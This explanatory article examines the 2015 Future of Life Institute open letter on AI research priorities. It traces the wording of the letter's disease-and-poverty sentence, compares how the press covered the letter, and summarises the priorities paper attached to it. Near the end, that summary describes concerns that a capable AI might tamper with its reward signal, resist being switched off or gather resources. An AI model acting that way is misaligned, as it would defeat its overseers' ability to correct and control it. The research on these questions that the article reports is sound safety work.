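# The 2015 open letter on AI and its line that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable"

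## What did the 2015 letter say about disease and poverty, and where did the wording come from?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a four-paragraph open letter on the direction of artificial intelligence (AI) research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that aims to reduce risks to humanity's survival, published it online on 11 January 2015. The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a longer paper listing questions for that research. Thousands of people signed, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many of the best-known AI researchers of the time.

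The letter's second paragraph includes a sentence about what AI might do for humanity, which ends by calling the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". Many headlines nevertheless presented the letter as a warning from Hawking and Musk. How far those headlines missed the point depends partly on how much hope the signatories had put into that sentence, which on a close reading is less hopeful than it first seems. Four of the signatories had published most of its wording the year before, in an article with a far more worried tone.

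### From a closed conference to a public letter

The letter grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers admitted no journalists and applied a version of the Chatham House Rule under which nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the attendance as 79 and credits Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, with paying for the event.

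After a morning of overview talks, the participants spent one session each on AI's economic effects, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, law and ethics, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to improve their own design could far surpass human ability. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. No session on the published program dealt with medicine or global poverty. The closest was the economics session, where speakers discussed how to reap the "economic bounty from AI" without too much damage to the labor market. So the sentence about disease and poverty does not appear to be a conclusion the conference reached, although the meeting was closed and participants may have discussed the subject informally.

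In an entry that the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) at Oxford posted that December, one participant mentioned signing a letter "circulated at the conference". Conn (2015) recalled in *2015*, a newsletter reviewing FLI's year, that "essentially everyone had signed" by the last day. People who weren't at the conference also signed. The caption to its group photograph includes Musk, but not Hawking or several of the leading AI researchers listed near the top of the letter.

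*AI Magazine*, the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reprinted the text in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a list of the earliest signatories. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, is first. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, is sixth. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, is 11th, followed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. All three had led the development of deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent progress. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, is 15th, Musk is 37th and Hawking is 46th. Somebody probably arranged the list, since it moves so neatly from AI researchers to entrepreneurs to philosophers and physicists, although the magazine's editor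 described it as the order of signing.

### Where the sentence stands in the letter

The letter is about 450 words long, and its first paragraph is a short history of AI research. The signatories wrote that for about twenty years, researchers had concentrated on "intelligent agents", meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. The signatories described intelligence as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. They credited shared theory, more data and more computing power with successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation, self-driving vehicles and a few other tasks.

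The letter's second paragraph first argues that once a capability moves from the laboratory into a product, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvement. It then describes a "broad consensus" that AI was progressing steadily and would affect society more and more. The sentence about disease and poverty comes next, and the paragraph ends with a call for research.

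The third paragraph contains the letter's recommendation, that research should aim to make AI systems robust and beneficial. The signatories put this plainly as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cited an earlier effort of this kind, a panel on long-term AI futures that the AAAI's president convened in 2008–09, and named law, economics and philosophy among the fields that could contribute. The fourth paragraph is a single sentence repeating that the research is important, timely and possible to start now.

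Disease and poverty appear only once in the letter, as a secondary point. The letter's only word for what might go wrong is "pitfalls". The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks) do not appear.

### The sentence, clause by clause

The sentence opens with "The potential benefits are huge" and gives the reason that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". The rest depends on this premise. If intelligence produced medicine, agriculture and law, more of it ought to produce more goods of the same sort.

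This argument has a gap because intelligence, though necessary for everything civilization offers, is not the only thing in short supply. People have often known how to prevent a disease or relieve a famine and failed to do it because they lacked money, peace or political will. The premise is also too broad, since human intelligence produced weapons too. The signatories wanted to establish that the stakes are high, which didn't require a complete argument, but the sentence doesn't give enough reason to expect an end to poverty.

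The letter then says that "we cannot predict what we might achieve when this intelligence is magnified by the ...". "This intelligence" is human intelligence, so the clause presents AI as a tool that people use to achieve things. The wording is also cautious, with "might" for the achievement and "may" for the tools.

The letter then says that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable". "Unfathomable" means too deep to measure or understand, so taken literally, the signatories denied only that an end to disease and poverty is beyond comprehension. Most readers will take the phrase to mean something closer to "not unthinkable", which is hardly more committal. On both readings, the claim is that the outcome is conceivable. It includes no probability or date, and it would remain true if AI never cured anyone. A researcher could honestly sign it whether they put the chance at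 one in a thousand or expected to see it happen within a lifetime.

The signatories used a cautious phrase, "not unfathomable", for a very large goal, the eradication of disease and poverty. In public health, eradication means permanently reducing a disease to zero cases worldwide, a stricter standard than controlling it or clearing it from one region. The signatories wrote of "disease" in general, not of malaria or polio, and they did not define poverty or explain how AI would end either one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) outlines possible routes in its answer to a question about benefits. Automating menial work could lead to a society of abundance "free of poverty and tedium", and a better grasp of complex biological systems could open a path to "conquering disease", though the answer begins by warning that it is difficult to tell at this stage. *The Future of Artificial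 Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), a commentary by the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) three weeks after the letter came out, makes the smaller claim that AI could speed up work in data-heavy fields, including health research.

The signatories used this hope as a reason for research. In the next sentence, they write that because of "the great potential of AI", people should study how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". They argued that so much good is at stake that it would be foolish to lose it through carelessness, whereas a more familiar argument for AI safety starts from the harm that a powerful system could do. Someone who thought the dangers of AI overblown could accept the signatories' argument without conceding anything about catastrophe.

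### The article of 2014

Most of the sentence had appeared eight months earlier, on 1 May 2014, in an article in the British newspaper The Independent (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Hawking and Russell wrote it with Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The release of *Transcendence*, a film with Johnny Depp about a superhuman machine mind, prompted the article. An earlier version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), had appeared in the Huffington Post by 22 April.

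All four authors later signed the letter. FLI's page now names only Hawking and Russell in its list of prominent signatories and gives Tegmark as the contact for questions, but the *AI Magazine* list includes both Wilczek and Tegmark.

| Part of the passage | 2014 article | 2015 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "The potential benefits are huge" | identical |
| Premise | "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence" | identical apart from spelling, and now joined on by "since" |
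| Forecast | "we cannot predict what we might achieve" | identical |
| What would end | "war, disease, and poverty" | "disease and poverty" |
| What the authors affirm of it | "would be high on anyone's list" | "are not unfathomable" |
| Next sentence | success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" | because the potential is great, research is important |
| The one after | "it might also be the last" | no counterpart |

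The letter's line leaves out war, and no source explains why. The reason may be that a hope of AI ending war would conflict with the first danger Hawking and his co-authors described in the article, that armed forces were considering weapons able to choose their own targets, but this is only a guess. FLI addressed such weapons in a separate open letter in July 2015.

The new ending turns a wish into a claim about feasibility. "High on anyone's list" describes something everyone wants, and the 2014 version strictly made no claim about whether AI could achieve it. The letter's signatories did claim that it was at least possible. The later version is therefore bolder about feasibility, despite its double negative, but narrower in scope. The edit also seems to have introduced a grammatical error, since "eradication" is singular and "are" is plural. The earlier "would be" works with either. Somebody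 probably replaced the end of the sentence without rereading the beginning.

The article and the letter differ most in what follows the hopeful passage. The article is hopeful for one paragraph, then warns that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", a warning the newspaper repeated directly under its headline. Hawking and his co-authors went on to discuss economic upheaval and machines that redesign themselves until they outwit human leaders, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem. They returned to "reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks" only in their last sentence, which is very close to the letter's call to reap the benefits while avoiding pitfalls. Whoever drafted the letter appears to have joined the article's hopeful opening to its ending, leaving out the frightening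 middle and softening "risks" to "potential pitfalls".

The omission did not reflect a change of mind, at least on Russell's part. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides with the same title as the talk on the Puerto Rico program, Russell told the audience that success would be the biggest event in human history and "It's important that it not be the last". Later, the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* in Hawking's last book reproduced much of the letter's first two paragraphs, changed "not unfathomable" to "possible", and restored the 2014 warning a few lines later. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, the book came out in October 2018 and was still in development when Hawking died, so an editor may have helped combine the passages.

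### Who wrote it

The sources that name drafters are reasonably consistent. According to FLI's FAQ page, the letter was an initiative of the institute, "especially the FLI founders" and Russell, in collaboration with AI researchers who included some of the signatories. The World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), which reprints the introduction to a *Quanta Magazine* interview, reports that Russell drafted the letter and was the first to sign it. Ju (2015), in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, reported that the computer scientists Bart Selman and Carla Gomes "helped write" it. In his chapter, Hawking credits FLI with the drafting and does not claim to have helped. The most likely history is that Russell wrote a draft, which FLI's founders and some colleagues then revised.

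One record suggests a different origin for the wording, but it deserves little weight. *AI Magazine*'s website lists ten authors for *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). These are just the letter's first ten signatories, including the two founders of the AI company Vicarious.

None of this settles who wrote the disease-and-poverty sentence, but the circumstantial evidence favors Russell. The slides already mentioned include the point that once performance crosses a "usability threshold", small improvements "are worth billions". The letter's second paragraph opens with the same point, two sentences before the sentence about disease and poverty. In *AI*, an undated talk, Russell moved from the premise "Everything we have is the product of intelligence" to a list of what success might mean, beginning with an end to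 war, disease and poverty. In March 2015, two months after the letter, Russell (2015) used the premise again in *Why robots must share our values* and concluded that if people can amplify intelligence "there is no limit to where the human race can go".

But Tegmark used the premise too. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* opens with his version, "Everything we love about civilization is a product of intelligence". Tegmark had also co-written the 2014 article, sat on the conference's organizing committee and led the institute. The overlap in wording and the four shared names make it practically certain that the sentence came from the article. It is not known who replaced "high on anyone's list" with "not unfathomable".

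### Dates, counts and a shortened summary

The letter was published on 11 January 2015, although FLI's site now dates it 28 October 2015. Galef (2015) announced it for FLI on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the full text under the same date. FLI's own list of its work, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Activities* (2015), also gives 11 January. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a CNET story of Monday 12 January, Statt (2015) reported that the institute had issued the letter on Sunday. The October date probably comes from the new website that, according to Conn, FLI launched that month. Other old material on the site, including the page on the January conference, is dated 12 October 2015.

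Accounts give different numbers of signatories mainly because people kept signing. CSER could report only the first few dozen. Three days later, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) reported "hundreds".

| When | Signatories | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | over 70 | CSER |
| 12 January 2015 | over 150 | press reports |
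| 14 January 2015 | "hundreds" | University of Washington |
| Winter 2015 issue, at press time | nearly 7,000 | *AI Magazine* reprint |
| Report for 2015 | over 8,600 | Future of Life Institute, annual report |
| Today's page, above the list of names | over 8,000 | Future of Life Institute, letter page |
| Today's page, at the top | 11,251 | Future of Life Institute, letter page |

The last two figures appear on the same page, and the lower one is evidently an old line that nobody updated. The smaller figures are the relevant ones for the letter as journalists first saw it. Thousands of people signed later, and many of them may have heard of the letter through the press.

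FLI's page also has a three-sentence summary above the full text, taken entirely from the letter's second paragraph. The summary's second sentence ends at "a product of human intelligence", where the letter has a semicolon. This omits the rest of the original sentence, including both the admission that nobody can predict the results and the hope of ending disease and poverty. The summary is undated, so it can't be used to explain how reporters handled the letter in January 2015. But someone who now reads only the summary will learn that the benefits are huge without seeing an example.

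## How did the press report the letter in January 2015?

News outlets began reporting the letter on 12 January, the day after FLI published it. Most of the reports compared here mentioned the hope of ending disease and poverty, though some shortened it or left it until near the end. The impression that the letter warned of doom came mainly from headlines, pictures and older remarks by Hawking and Musk that reporters added.

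### Ten news reports compared

FLI's announcement of the letter, by Galef, lists 13 outlets as "sample media coverage". This section starts from that list to avoid hand-picking the worst headlines. FLI may have preferred coverage it liked, although it did include some alarming stories. Five of the 13 articles were not available to read (those from CNBC, The Independent, ZDNet, World News Views and The Economic Times). Of the other eight, one, in Popular Science, attacks other outlets' coverage, which leaves seven news reports. Three more, from The Register, io9 and Vice, bring the total to ten.

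Four of the ten headlines were about a threat. In CNET's headline for Statt's story, experts signed a letter "to Protect Mankind From Machines". Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* was just as dramatic, and the science blog io9 called the document a warning in *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was the least accurate of the four, because "rein in" means hold back and the signatories had recommended "expanded research", though of a particular kind.

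The other six headlines were calmer. The Telegraph had "Top scientists call for caution over artificial intelligence". IndustryWeek ran *Scientists Urge Artificial Intelligence Safety Focus* (2015), a reprint from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). CIO, a magazine for technology managers, had *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. The Verge's headline began *Elon Musk and scientists agree* and continued "we need to make sure AI helps humanity". The Register's *Hawking and friends* used the letter's line about AI doing what we want, with a joke underneath about not being enslaved. Vice's *Artificial Intelligence Might Not Kill Us After All* treated the letter as good news.

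| Report | Message of the headline | Hawking or Musk in the headline, subheading or opening paragraph | Disease-and-poverty sentence | Older warnings by the two men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, Statt (opening paragraphs only) | protect mankind | no | cut, with an ellipsis | none |
| BBC | rein in research | yes | paraphrased | Hawking quoted |
| Live Science | don't let AI take over | yes | shortened | both quoted |
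| The Telegraph | call for caution | no | in full | both quoted |
| The Verge, *Elon Musk and scientists agree* | make sure AI helps | yes | in full, then repeated | Musk paraphrased |
| IndustryWeek (AFP) | focus on safety | yes | in full | none |
| CIO | develop AI sensibly | no | absent | none |
| The Register | AI must do what we want | yes | altered | both quoted |
| io9, Gizmodo | letter of warning | yes | in full | none |
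| Vice | AI might not kill us | yes | in full | both paraphrased |

Eight of the ten reports included the disease-and-poverty sentence in some form, and five quoted it in full. The rest of CNET's story could conceivably have mentioned it. Four reports quoted older warnings by Hawking or Musk and two more paraphrased them, so readers were likely to see both the hope and the warnings.

Seven other reports, gathered less systematically, gave the hope less space. The Guardian and TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015) quoted the sentence in full, and ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* quoted the end of it. The other four left it out: The Drum's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk sign responsible AI research pledge* (2015), the International Business Times, Business Standard's *Scientists warn of dangers of artificial intelligence* (2015)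 and Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*. Business Standard ran an Indian news agency's summary of The Independent's story, so The Independent may still have mentioned the hope. Gizmodo's writer used the letter to introduce five bleak scenarios, including near-total unemployment and swarms of tiny machines that devour everything.

In total, 11 of the 17 reports included the sentence in some form. If all five missing articles left it out, the share would fall to half. The claim that the press ignored the letter's optimism is therefore wrong in general, though it is true of several reports.

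### What reporters did to the sentence

CNET made the most striking cut. Statt quoted the letter as far as "a product of human intelligence", then used an ellipsis to skip to "We recommend expanded research". Readers learned that the benefits were huge but not what any of them might be. The ellipsis also removed the sentence about avoiding pitfalls, so Statt probably wasn't trying to keep only the frightening parts. The alarm in the story came from his own first line, about a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which he described as decades away.

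The Drum went further and removed the clause about disease and poverty without marking the cut, so its quotation runs straight from the tools AI may provide to the importance of research. Yet its headline, about a pledge for "maximum societal benefit", was one of the most positive. CIO also left out the clause, in a sober story mostly about the priorities document, the longer paper attached to the letter. io9 and TechCentral.ie printed the whole sentence under headlines about risks and perils. Whether a reporter kept the line seems to have had little to do with the headline's tone, and the simplest explanation for many of the cuts is a lack of space in short news stories.

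Live Science made the letter's sentence sound more hopeful by shortening it. It joined the opening words, "The potential benefits are huge", to the closing words about the eradication of disease and poverty. This cut, among other things, the signatories' admission that they could not predict what people might achieve with AI. The Telegraph quoted the full sentence, but its summary above the story said that AI "has the potential to eradicate disease and poverty" and attributed this to the "world's top scientists". The signatories had made the much weaker claim that this was "not unfathomable".

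The BBC's paraphrase was more careful. It raised the possibility that later systems would "perhaps realise such lofty ambitions as eradicating disease and poverty". This kept the letter's uncertainty but made a small and probably innocent change. The letter describes human intelligence magnified by AI tools, while the BBC described AI systems realizing the ambitions themselves.

The Register quoted the sentence in a way that damaged its logic. In the letter, the benefits are huge "since" civilization is a product of intelligence. The Register ended its first quotation at "huge" and began a new sentence with "Since", so the point about civilization became a reason why nobody can predict the future. It also replaced "but the" with "[and the]", which removed the contrast between what the signatories could not predict and what they could still imagine. The article ended with the hope of ending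 disease and poverty, followed by a footnote about the actor Morgan Freeman, who sat on FLI's advisory board but had not signed.

AFP quoted the sentence accurately but made the letter's tone seem more worried than it was. The report's last paragraph listed "concerns raised in the letter", including indiscriminate automatic weapons and losing control of AI systems. Those concerns appear in the attached priorities document, while the letter itself refers only to "pitfalls". The difference matters little for understanding what the signatories cared about, since they referred readers to the document, but it matters for judging the tone of the four paragraphs they signed.

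Three outlets reported that the letter was more hopeful than readers might expect from some of its signatories. The Register called its tone "considerably more upbeat" than Hawking and Musk's warnings. The Verge's *Elon Musk and scientists agree* described it as "more measured" than Musk's posts on Twitter and repeated the words about disease and poverty as a pull quote. Vice made the change of tone its main story, contrasting the letter with the earlier Huffington Post article in which Hawking and his co-authors had warned that creating AI might be the last thing humanity did. The Vice piece ended by suggesting that if people could harness AI against poverty and disease, "maybe we'll even be better than OK".

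Some reporters noticed that the letter discussed AI's benefits, which critics would later accuse the press of missing. Even International Business Times, which left out the sentence about disease and poverty, reported near the end of its article that the letter was meant to highlight AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

### Pictures and captions

Several outlets printed the same AFP story, so its text can be roughly separated from its presentation. IndustryWeek ran it under a plain headline. The science news site Phys.org ran it as *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), with a photograph of Roboy, a humanoid robot built at the University of Zurich. The Star, in Malaysia, also ran it as *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), but added a caption before the first sentence. It began the caption with "PREVENTING A DYSTOPIAN FUTURE" and wrote that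 the scientists feared "a real threat to humanity", whereas the AFP reporter had written only of "dangers to society".

Other pictures came from science fiction. The Guardian quoted the disease-and-poverty sentence in full beneath a picture of a Terminator, the killer robot of the films. IFLScience, a popular science site, wrote in its image caption that leading thinkers wanted to act now "to prevent the creation of terminators". Nothing in the letter is about humanoid robots, but editors had few obvious ways to illustrate a letter about research priorities, and readers recognize a film robot.

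The BBC had a more relevant picture, a video of Hawking, but its caption gave his view that humans "couldn't compete and would be superseded". Anyone reading from the top saw a headline about reining in research, then a prediction of humanity's defeat, and further down the hope of ending disease and poverty. Live Science put a link to "5 Reasons to Fear Robots" in its account of the letter, directly after the line about AI systems doing what we want. The Register's article was one of the three that pointed out the letter's upbeat tone, but its web address includes the words "terror bots alert".

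### The older remarks by Hawking and Musk

Two remarks from the previous autumn appeared repeatedly in the January reports. Musk made his on 24 October 2014, at a conference celebrating the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recounts that he was answering a question from the audience. He guessed that AI was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat, meaning a threat to its survival. He then suggested some regulatory oversight and compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

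Musk had hedged his remark about the "biggest existential threat" with "guess" and "probably", but most reports soon dropped the hedges. Three days later, Kedmey (2014) wrote in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* that Musk had issued his warning "in no uncertain terms". By January, The Telegraph, The Register and Live Science were all reporting that Musk had called AI our or humanity's "biggest existential threat". ITPro was unusual in quoting the remark at length, including the word "guess". Reporters did not invent Musk's alarm, since he had also compared AI to summoning a demon and tweeted in August 2014 that it was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", but they made a guess sound like a settled judgment.

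Hawking made the remark in a BBC interview published on 2 December 2014. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the interviewer had asked about an upgrade to the technology Hawking used to communicate, which included a basic form of AI. Hawking answered that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had been very useful, but he feared that "full artificial intelligence", able to match or surpass humans, "could spell the end of the human race". He thought it might redesign itself faster and faster, while people remained limited by slow biological evolution.

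The word "full" in Hawking's remark separates the useful tools of 2014 from the future machines that worried him. The Telegraph and the International Business Times kept both the word and his praise for existing systems. In January, however, Live Science and the BBC itself reported only that Hawking had said AI could "spell the end of the human race", and The Register quoted him as saying "true" instead of "full". To readers who saw only the shortened remark, Hawking seemed to think that any further work on AI might be fatal, which would make his signature on a letter about reaping its benefits puzzling.

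The BBC's December article had already paired Hawking with Musk, adding Musk's phrase "biggest existential threat" to its report of Hawking's interview. It also gave several paragraphs to Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge for a "decently long time" and AI to help solve many of the world's problems. Much of the January coverage paired Hawking and Musk again, but the BBC's report of the letter did not include Carpenter. ITPro did include a dissenter, ending its story with Google chairman Eric Schmidt, who had called such worries "misguided".

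Reporters had good reason to mention the remarks, since two of the most famous signatories had recently spoken publicly about the subject and readers would reasonably want to know why they had signed. Most reports made clear that the quotations were older, with phrases such as "last month" or "previously said". But the remarks were much stronger than the letter, and next to "the end of the human race", the letter's "pitfalls" could easily read as a polite way of saying the same thing. The International Business Times used "The end of the human race" as a subheading, though the story quoted nothing like that from the letter.

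### How two signatories became the authors

Hawking and Musk were also the signatories readers were most likely to know, which helps explain their prominence in the coverage. Seven of the ten reports in the table mentioned at least one of them near the top, and the Verge's headline named "Elon Musk" separately from the "scientists". CSER had no need to attract a general audience, and its notice of 11 January lists Stuart Russell and other AI researchers first, naming Hawking and Musk only later, among the center's own advisers. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, also opened with "some of the biggest players in Artificial Intelligence", though Hawking's warning followed in the second paragraph.

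Musk's own tweets helped to associate him with the letter. According to Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015), he announced it on 11 January to 1.44 million Twitter followers. He credited the "World's top artificial intelligence developers" and accurately described the letter as a call for safety research. The Verge reported that he then retweeted a joke in which people ask the first AI whether there is a god and it replies, "There is now". The joke offered reporters more vivid material than a list of research priorities.

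Both men also sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, as The Register and io9 reported. They were therefore closer to the project than most signatories, but they did not write the letter. Most reports correctly credited it to FLI, including those by the BBC, The Verge, The Register and Vice, although none of these four mentioned Russell's part in drafting it.

Other stories made Hawking and Musk increasingly central to the letter. The International Business Times wrote that senior figures from Google and Microsoft, along with academics from Oxford and MIT, had "joined" the two men in signing, which implied that the pair had signed first, although both names were well down the early list. Latin Post wrongly reported that Musk and Hawking had "issued" the letter. The information box on the letter's Wikipedia page still lists its authors as "Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, and dozens of artificial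 intelligence experts", although the text below correctly says that FLI drafted it.

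## Was it a mistake to read the letter as a warning of doom?

People involved with the letter began complaining about the coverage within days. They were right that the letter's four paragraphs don't predict a catastrophe. But several of the people behind the letter did fear one, and the longer paper attached to it proposed research on losing control of AI. Reporters were therefore partly right to sense worry behind the calm text, even where their headlines misdescribed it.

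### The complaint

The fiercest critic of the coverage was the journalist Erik Sofge, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He accused many journalists of lying to readers, not merely missing the point. He found the letter and its attachment "remarkably even-handed" and used the CNET and BBC headlines as his main examples of bad reporting, noting that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. He argued that reporters relied instead on old remarks by Hawking and Musk, who were not AI researchers, because frightening stories attract readers and more reporting would have made the stories less frightening.

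Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped with the letter, told Sofge that it was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to more immediate problems. Selman called superintelligence "one angle that you could worry about" but "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned that a system with a high-level goal might reach it in a way nobody had anticipated. Sofge gave the example of a mortgage company's software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data.

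Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told Sofge she was alarmed that the media had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. The institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, had the same complaint. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), he asked readers to consider how the media could describe the letter within a day as "apocalyptic" and "warning of a robot uprising". Neither phrase appears in the ten headlines compared earlier, although several came close.

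The letter's text supports those who call that reading a mistake. It contains no mention of extinction or superintelligence, and its signatories asked for more research. Someone who read only its four paragraphs could not have told that anyone involved feared for humanity's survival.

Sofge's charge of lying is much harder to defend, since most of the reports mentioned the hope of ending disease and poverty, and a bad headline written in a hurry is not a lie. Selman and Krakovna knew what they had wanted the letter to do, but they also had a reason to prefer the calm reading, because alarming headlines could embarrass the researchers who had just signed.

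### Why reporters looked for something darker

FLI was not a neutral sponsor. It described itself at the time as "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). The University of Washington, announcing that two of its professors had signed, said the institute was then concentrating on the possible risks of human-level AI. Readers needed to know this because a call for safety research means something different coming from people who worry about human extinction than from, say, a trade association.

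FLI also spread the kind of news it complained about. Galef (2015), in *April 2015 Newsletter*, told the institute's supporters that Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had "joined the ranks of many AI experts" worried about superintelligent AI. Seven weeks later Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, objected that the media "relentlessly" covered the concerns of Musk, Hawking and Gates. FLI could consistently want publicity for a worry and dislike how newspapers handled it, but after advertising famous people's fears, it had little reason to expect reporters to write about software verification instead.

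Tegmark's essay lists eight bad ideas. The first is scaremongering, and the other seven are all arguments against worrying. He answered the claim that human-level AI won't arrive in our lifetime by reporting that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference gave it a better than 50% chance. He answered the claim that AI isn't malevolent by saying that people who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose hill is in the way. He ended by predicting that thinking machines would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humankind, depending on how people prepared. So Tegmark thought doom was possible, but didn't think the letter predicted it.

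Even a sympathetic signatory overstated the letter's warning. Tilli's (2015) Slate article, *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, listed four alarming headlines about the letter and summarized it in three claims. The third was that AI could help humanity greatly but "can also be extremely damaging", which is stronger than anything in the letter. Galef's newsletter nonetheless recommended the article as "thoughtful".

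### The priorities document

Reporters could fairly treat the attached paper as part of the letter, because the signatories referred readers to it. The Future of Life Institute's version of the paper, dated 23 January 2015, credits Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark with drafting the first version and names 17 other people who commented, including Selman, Demis Hassabis and the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz. That version is dated 12 days after the letter and may differ from what reporters first saw. But the AFP reporter had already found loss of control among the document's concerns on 12 January.

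The short-term topics come first and are mostly practical. In economics, the drafters wanted forecasts of which jobs would disappear and in what order, and studies of policies such as a basic income. In law, they asked who should be liable when self-driving cars crash. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The drafters also asked whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be defined and enforced, and how to protect privacy from machines that interpret camera footage and emails.

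The computer science topics fall under four headings, three of them with a question an engineer might ask:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets the specification doesn't also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). The drafters' example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which empties its own container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.
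- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to intervene once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?").

The document repeats the disease-and-poverty sentence word for word, but none of its research topics is about medicine. Poverty comes up only indirectly, in the economics section, where the drafters noted that AI might greatly increase total wealth while distributing it more unequally. They proposed research on how to avoid losing AI's benefits and left the work of achieving those benefits to others.

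The long-term section, which fills about three of the document's eight pages before the references, concerns systems that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The drafters argued that few researchers would confidently call the probability of such systems negligible, though they did not claim that it was high. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. They wrote that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire.

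They then went through the same four headings with higher stakes. Under validity, they warned that a very capable system trained by rewards might learn to tamper with the reward signal instead of doing its job. Under security, they suggested "containers" for systems that might behave badly. The argument about control is the most worrying. If a system picks whatever actions best complete its task, avoiding being switched off becomes a useful step, even though nobody asked for it, because the system can't complete the task once it is off. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources. The drafters wanted research on designs that would not resist correction.

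The drafters discussed superintelligence last, mostly by quoting others. They quoted the 2009 report of the AAAI panel mentioned in the letter. The panel found "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still favored more research. They also quoted a 2014 paper in which Horvitz set out the aims of a long-running Stanford study of AI. He raised the concern that people might lose control to superintelligences that ignore human wishes and "threaten humanity", and asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?"

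Sofge knew about this material and explained that FLI had included it for the sake of an "extreme minority" of researchers. That understates its importance, given how much space it fills and who the drafters were. But Horvitz asked whether the danger was real and how to find out, and nobody in the document said it was. The headline "Don't let artificial intelligence take over" presented a research question as an emergency. "Scientists want research on whether AI could escape human control" would have been accurate.

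### Musk's donation and Sofge's correction

On 15 January, four days after the letter came out, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted him as saying that leading AI researchers considered safety important, and adding, "I agree with them". CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. This plan was close to the program in the priorities document.

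Musk's own explanation was much less calm. In a video announcement, he described some of the possible outcomes as severe and said, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur."

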